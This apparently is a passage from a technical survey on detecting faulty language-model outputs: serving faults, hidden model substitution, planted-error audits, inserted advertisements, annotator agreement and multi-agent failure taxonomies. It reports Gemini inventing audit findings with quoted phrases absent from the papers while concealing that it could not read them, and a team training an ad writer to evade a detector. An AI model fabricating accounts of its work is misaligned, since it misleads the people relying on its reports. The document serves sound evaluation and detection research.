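Such a small increase can matter because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. The model picks an unsuitable token about once in 1,000 draws at temperature 1, and about once in 47 at 1.2. As in a repetition loop, each stray token also makes further nonsense more likely. The nonsense quoted from Grok Lite consists of ordinary English words, unlike that mixture of scripts, but a few short samples can't rule out a similar cause.

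### Checking scripts and languages

The easiest test is to check for characters from an unexpected script. Every character has a standard code that identifies its script, so a program can flag Thai in an answer to an English prompt. The program needs exceptions for translations, foreign names and the Greek letters in formulas. A spike in the share of flagged answers is better evidence of a fault than any single flagged answer.

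A script check can't detect a Spanish word in an English answer, since both languages use the Latin alphabet. Checking the language of each word would help there, but it would still pass Grok's English word salad. The table shows what each check should find, judging from how it works:

| Output | Unexpected script | Wrong language | Improbable for the same model run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: a Thai greeting in an English answer | yes | yes | yes |
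| ChatGPT: "submarine-else que quesieras" | no | yes | yes |
| Grok: "people stable stage right" | no | no | yes |
| Claude: a fluent but weaker answer from the wrong server | no | no | perhaps not |

A program can check whether generated code has valid syntax. Models also make syntax errors when nothing is wrong with the server, so again the operator should look for a sudden rise in their rate.

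### Comparing with a server that works

The decisive test is to run the same prompt, with the same weights and settings, on a server known to work. If only the suspect server produces nonsense, the fault is in serving.

Comparing the two texts word for word raises too many false alarms because of rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running models with little memory, recommends comparing token scores within a tolerance and judging sampled text statistically.

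Karvonen and colleagues have the reference server read the suspect server's answer instead of writing its own. At each position, it works out which token it would have chosen and how far the actual token fell short:

δ = (*u*(*r*) + *τg*(*r*)) − (*u*(*s*) + *τg*(*s*)).

Here *r* is the reference server's choice and *s* is the suspect server's. As before, *u* is a token's score and *τ* is the temperature. The sampling program adds a random number, *g*, to each token's score. Both servers must use the same random seed so that their values of *g* match.

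At temperature 0, δ is the reference server's highest token score minus its score for the token the suspect server produced. Suppose the reference server gives "the" a score of 18.4, "a" 18.3 and a Thai token 2.1. If the suspect server produced "a", δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it produced the Thai token, δ is 16.3. When both servers worked correctly, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

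This method suits intermittent faults because it judges text that already exists, whereas running the prompt again might produce a good answer. It works only if someone saved the faulty text. Engineers can collect text to check without reading anyone's private conversations by sending neutral test prompts to the live servers.

To test the method on rare faults, Karvonen and colleagues made a server ignore the token scores 1% of the time and instead pick at random from the 2 or 32 most probable tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, they detected both versions from modest amounts of text. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging δ did not reveal the two-token version, because ordinary differences between graphics processors had about as large an effect. They detected it in samples of 10,000 tokens by setting all but the most extreme values of δ to zero before averaging.

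### When the random seed is unknown

*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the returned text and a local copy of the model. Its purpose is to catch companies that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. For each answer it computes

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

summing over the tokens. A token's surprisal *s* is minus the logarithm of its probability, *H* is the surprisal expected at that position and σ² its variance. Subtracting *H* keeps the test from flagging text that is naturally hard to predict, such as a list of random numbers.

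Suppose an answer has an expected total surprisal of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. One stray token with a probability of one in a billion adds about 21, so *z* is about 2.1, and two such tokens raise it to about 4.1. *API-TAIL* counts answers above 3, so in this example it would miss a single stray Thai word, although δ would detect it immediately.

Honest companies use different temperatures, so the program first picks the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero. A higher temperature shifts the scores of all the answers, while a substitute model produces outliers. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the median detection rate across 16 test settings was 99%, but the rate in one setting was 0%. None of these tests involved a serving fault, and adjusting the temperature might hide a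 fault that affects every answer equally.

A service's answers can differ from the reference without there being a fault. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's original weights. Companies may compress or retrain a model on purpose. In a smaller check of five services by Karvonen and colleagues, two of the three that differed most were using an older prompt format. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

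These methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on Claude or Grok, but they can still compare a model's answers across platforms. Claude's second and third faults affected only Anthropic's own service, so a customer who sent the same prompts to that service and to Bedrock could have found stray characters only in the answers from Anthropic's service.

### When and where it began

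A serving fault usually starts when someone changes the system, so the operator should compare the time the fault began with the record of changes. Grouping failures by chip, server, platform and region narrows the search further.

People who can reach a model only through its API can still watch for sudden changes at little cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested a single token and tracked its log-probability, which was enough to detect one extra step of training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) used prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, because a small change to the model makes one of them clearly more likely. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight.

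Such sparse sampling often misses intermittent faults. With five prompts each sent three times a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would appear in at least one of the 15 on only 11% of days. The fault would also look like noise, since the method counts a change only if it lasts at least four days.

### Stray words and inserted subjects

A stray Thai word and Grok's remarks about South Africa can both appear suddenly in answers to unrelated prompts. But the Thai word doesn't fit the grammar of its sentence, and the next stray token may be a Chinese character or a misplaced bracket. An off-topic insertion like Grok's is fluent, may run to several sentences, and keeps the same meaning even when its wording varies. Grouping passages by meaning therefore puts the insertions together and leaves the stray tokens scattered.

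If a faulty server keeps favouring one token, recurrence won't distinguish the fault from an altered system prompt, but comparison with the reference server will. The reference server would assign the stray word a very low probability, but given the same weights and the altered system prompt, it would probably have mentioned South Africa too.

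## Testing the tests: planted errors and agreement between annotators

Researchers need outputs with known faults to measure how well a detector works. They can plant the faults themselves or ask people to label failures that arose naturally. But planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and people may disagree about the labels.

### Three errors in every paper

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine, then asked a language model to find them. Each paper got a misspelling (e.g. "efficency"), a reversed claim (e.g. "deteriorations" in place of "improvements") and an absurd phrase (e.g. "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). The researchers recorded each error's page, original wording and replacement.

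They tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 of the papers. It received links in batches of different sizes and had to fetch the documents itself:

| Papers per batch | Papers in total | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

The first two rates are based on too few errors to tell whether they differ. The drop to 2.8% is not due to chance. Gemini found none of the errors in four of the six batches of eight, and at most two of the 24 errors in each of the other two.

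### Reports of errors that don't exist

Gemini couldn't process the batches of eight, but its output never indicated this. It returned the table the researchers had asked for, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The table listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which don't appear in any of the papers.

These inventions matched the style of the phrases the researchers had planted, so they would have convinced a reader who expected absurdities. Checking grammar or format wouldn't have exposed them, because the fabricated reports looked just like the genuine ones.

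Planted errors reveal the problem because a program can look up every phrase in both the document and the list of planted errors:

| Phrase | In the document? | On the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dolphin choir", reported | yes | yes | planted error found |
| a misspelling by the paper's own authors, reported | yes | no | someone has to check it |
| "telepathic squirrel", reported | no | no | fabrication |
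| "dolphin choir", not reported | yes | yes | planted error missed |

Any auditing system can reject findings that quote text the document doesn't contain. Parekh and colleagues recommend this check, which doesn't require planted errors. It won't catch a model that quotes a real sentence and wrongly calls it an error. It also can't reveal errors the model missed, which is what the list of planted errors is for.

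Reported errors that weren't planted are harder to score. In one test, Gemini reported six errors in a single paper, none of them planted, and the researchers didn't determine whether the paper already contained them. Every paper in the test had three planted errors, so the test also can't show how often Gemini would report errors in a paper that has none.

In one nearly correct finding, Gemini reported "disco dance" where a paper contained "volcano dance". Parekh and colleagues suggest that Gemini reconstructed the phrase from partial context instead of reading it. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, because Gemini invented a "disco-dancing warehouse" as well.

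Whether such a finding counts depends on the matching rule. Exact matching rejects it. A common similarity score divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two phrases. Here the score is 2 × 8/(11 + 13), or 0.67, so a program that accepts anything above 0.6 would count the error as found, while one that requires 0.8 would not. Scoring the location and the wording separately avoids this problem.

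### Batch size or broken links

Parekh and colleagues advise auditing only a few documents at a time. However, the batches that failed contained eight papers, and Gemini had found 15 of the 21 errors in a batch of seven, so one extra paper is unlikely to explain such a large drop in performance.

The researchers point out that Gemini may instead have failed to open the links and made up the findings because it had nothing to read. Pasting the text of eight papers into the prompt would test this. The fabrication is certain under either explanation, because the phrases aren't in the papers. The researchers ran each batch only once, on one model, so the success rates may not apply to other runs or models.

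The evidence for differences between types of error is weaker. Excluding the batches of eight, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed claims. Parekh and colleagues conclude that models are most likely to miss plausible errors. But a gap between 9 and 6 out of 12 would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The absurd phrases also weren't independent, because "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 in the scored papers. A model that had found it once could search for it again.

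Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than 21.1% of the errors.

### Advertisements planted in answers

An advertisement inserted into a chatbot's answer is closer to an off-topic insertion than a misspelling is. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and Bevendorff, 2024) introduced a dataset of answers containing such advertisements. Small models trained on it found over 90% of the advertisements, and over 90% of what they flagged was correct. Large language models given only instructions struggled.

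The dataset became the training material for a 2025 competition at Touché, a yearly series of shared tasks, which Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of Touché 2025*. For the test, the organisers made new data in four steps:

1. They collected 9,062 questions on subjects such as appliances, beauty and holidays.
2. They sent the questions to four search engines that write their answers with language models, and collected 35,416 answers.
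3. They took 11,613 real products and services from search advertisements.
4. They had several language models insert advertisements for these products into some of the answers.

The test set for detection contained 6,748 answers, of which 2,055 (30.5%) included an advertisement. The organisers ranked the detectors by F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of advertisements found:

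F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

These entries show how differently detectors can fail:

| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, DeBERTa | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Git Gud, DeBERTa (second version) | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| JU-NLP, MPNet (first version) | 0.305 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
| Pirate Passau, Llama 3.1 with examples | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The third entry's precision equals the share of answers with advertisements, so it must have flagged nearly every answer. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.467, and five of the twelve submitted detectors scored no higher. The Llama model flagged only two of the 6,748 answers.

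The winning team had expected much higher scores. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 in the team's own tests. The team had trained its detectors on the 2024 data, which covered fewer search engines and fewer models that insert advertisements. The organisers trained their own detector on data made the same way as the test set, and it found 97.9% of the advertisements with a precision of 95.3%. Much of the winner's shortfall therefore probably came from the mismatch between training and test data, which also affected detectors based on embeddings.

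The mistakes of the organisers' detector show which clues it had learned. In the answers that competitors generated, it raised false alarms on bold text, headings, very positive wording and the verb "consider". It missed some advertisements for products nearly identical to the subject of the question, such as a PlayStation 4 in an answer about playing online on a PS4.

A writer who knows the detector can also avoid the clues it relies on. TeamCMU trained a program to write advertisements that the team's own detector would miss. That detector then found 23% of the team's advertisements, compared with 66% of those from other teams.

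### New models and new styles

The competition changed several things at once, so it can't show which change hurt the detectors most. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of two of them in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained detectors on the 2025 data, then rewrote the 1,904 advertisements in a test set with newer models, new styles or both, keeping the question, the original answer and the product the same.

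The hardest style was covert and rational, in which the advertisement hides its purpose and gives factual reasons for choosing the product. The table shows the share of advertisements that three of the detectors found:

| Advertisements in the test | Random forest | MPNet | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models and prompts | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.998 |
| Newer models, original prompts | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.998 |
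| Mostly original models, covert and rational | 0.461 | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| Newer models, covert and rational | 0.430 | 0.592 | 0.989 |

The random forest is a simple classifier that uses only which words occur in a sentence. MPNet evaluates pairs of sentences, and ModernBERT labels every token in the context of the whole answer. Style reduced the performance of the random forest and MPNet more than the change of model did, while ModernBERT was barely affected by either.

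ModernBERT apparently had little difficulty with unfamiliar products. The organisers had split the data so that no advertisement appeared in both the training and test sets, and ModernBERT still found 99.8% of those in the test set.

Finding the exact words of an advertisement is harder than noticing that there is one. ModernBERT's F1 score for marking the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advertising text was 0.798 on the original test set and about 0.69 on covert, rational advertisements. Finding the exact words matters for removing advertisements without damaging the answer, so Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* asks teams to detect advertisements, mark them and rewrite the answer without them. Its test set is unpublished, so teams can't tune their programs to it.

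### Whether planted insertions resemble natural ones

Touché's example is an answer about cheap coffee makers. It describes three machines and reaches a natural end, but a question about drinking cold brew on the go follows, and then praise for a tea company's bottle. The insertion is easy to spot because another model added it to a finished answer.

Real advertisements might not form a separate passage. Heineking and colleagues describe proposals in which advertisers bid for influence over the probability of each token. The whole answer could then lean towards a product, and nobody could mark where the advertisement begins. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real generated advertisements, so nobody could check how closely the planted ones resemble real ones.

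The planted advertisements also differ from the insertions that Grok and ChatGPT produced, because the advertisements suit the question and the product changes from one answer to the next. Counting how often one subject recurs across unrelated prompts would therefore detect Grok's remarks about South Africa but not these advertisements. A detector trained to recognise sales language would probably miss ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

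A test with planted insertions is more informative if it varies their model, style and position, and if some of those variants are absent from training. It should also include harmless text that resembles an insertion. TeamCMU did this in its training data by adding answers that mentioned products purely for information.

### Agreement beyond chance

Planted errors come with their own labels, but people have to label natural ones. If two people sort the same outputs independently, the share on which they agree indicates how clear the categories are. Some agreement arises by chance, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

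κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 outputs contains a fabrication. Each answers "yes" 50 times, and they agree on 80 outputs. If they answered at random at these rates, they would both say "yes" on 25% of outputs and both say "no" on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa, the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

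The same 80% agreement can be meaningless when a failure is rare. Suppose two annotators each call 10 of 100 outputs garbled but choose entirely different ones. They still agree on the 80 outputs that neither chose. The agreement expected by chance is now 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or −0.11. A negative value means they agreed less often than chance would produce.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, so larger groups need either a value for each pair or a measure for several annotators, such as Fleiss' kappa. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how language models coordinate, used four annotators and reported both. The values for the six pairs can reveal an annotator who reads the categories differently, which an average can hide.

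### Fourteen ways for agents to fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied this measure to systems in which several language models work on a task together and exchange messages. They developed a classification called MAST from 150 traces, or records of what the models wrote and did. Expert annotators compared their labels and revised the categories over several rounds, arriving at 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the results.

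The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, which would correspond to 94% raw agreement if chance agreement were 50%, so trained people can apply the definitions consistently. People who had no part in revising the categories might agree less, and good agreement on common failure modes could hide confusion about a rare one.

Cemri and colleagues then published over 1,600 labelled traces from seven systems. Few teams could read that many long records by hand, so the researchers also built a judge model to assign MAST labels and report that they validated it.

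Raw accuracy would be a poor way to validate such a judge. If the average trace shows two of the 14 modes, a judge that always answers "no" gets 12 of 14 labels right on average, or 86%, with a kappa of 0. A better test compares the judge's labels with human labels separately for each mode.

Judges can also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems, gave three additional judge models the final answers and the correct answers. Even with the same definitions, the judges assigned different causes to some failures. A final answer contains little evidence of some faults, such as a run that never ended properly.

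### How a good score hides a useless category

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier assigns each label to each true type. In this invented example, a classifier has sorted 1,000 failed outputs. The rows are the true types and the columns are the classifier's labels:

| True type | Fabrication | Off-topic insertion | Garbled text | Detached output | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (900) | 880 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 97.8% |
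| Off-topic insertion (60) | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3% |
| Garbled text (30) | 2 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Detached output (10) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The classifier labels 958 of 1,000 cases correctly (95.8%) but misses every case of detached output. This failure isn't apparent from kappa either, which is a respectable 0.77 given an expected chance agreement of about 81.6%.

The average recall across the four types, weighted equally, is only 69%. Touché ranked entries in a 2026 competition on detecting fallacies by a similar average, macro F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for each type. For the four types here, it is 0.66. The competition also counted missing and invalid labels as wrong, so a program couldn't raise its score by skipping difficult cases.

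The matrix shows that the classifier labeled nine of the ten detached outputs as fabrications, perhaps because it had no access to the source. Comparing each output with its source might separate the two types.

A report should also give the number of examples. If the classifier's true recall for detached output were 26%, it would still miss all ten examples about 5% of the time. Planting more detached outputs would give a more precise estimate, at least for the kind planted.

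### Two failures in one output

The table assumes that each output fails in only one way, but Gemini's invented audits were no longer based on the papers and also consisted of specific false claims.

If each output can have only one label, even a perfect classifier will miss some failures in outputs that have more than one type. Suppose 100 fabrications occur alone and 30 occur inside inserted paragraphs. A classifier that labels those 30 as insertions can find at most 100 of the 130 fabrications, or 77%.

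Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each type is better. Each type then has its own table of hits, misses and false alarms, and its own kappa for agreement between annotators. The report can also give the share of outputs for which every answer was right. If an output contains an insertion and a fabrication and the classifier finds only the fabrication, the output counts as a hit for fabrication and a miss for insertion, and it lowers that share.

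### Failures that fit no category

A classifier that must choose among known types will put a new type of failure into one of them, and people can do the same. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failed runs to MAST. Two fitted clearly, but the third, in which agents that were supposed to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint, matched no single failure mode.

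A classification also depends on the cases people used to build it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The agents mainly failed to correct errors and to reach sound joint decisions. Many of these failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Kappa measures only how consistently annotators apply the categories, so they can agree perfectly while using a list that omits such problems.

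An "unknown" category is for failures that don't fit any known type. In a simple version, the program assigns it whenever the best-fitting type scores below a threshold. To test this, a researcher can leave one known type out of training and count how many of its examples the program labels "unknown". The researcher also has to count how many failures of the trained types the program labels "unknown" by mistake.

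Suppose 70% of the new type and 8% of the familiar ones go to "unknown". If 50 of 10,000 failures are of the new type, the category will contain 35 of them and 796 familiar failures. Only about 4% of its contents will be new, which is the usual difficulty with rare failures. Grouping the contents by meaning or wording could bring the 35 together if they resemble one another, and someone could then read them and decide whether they need their own category. A new type that strongly resembles an old one would still be missed, because its score would stay above the threshold.
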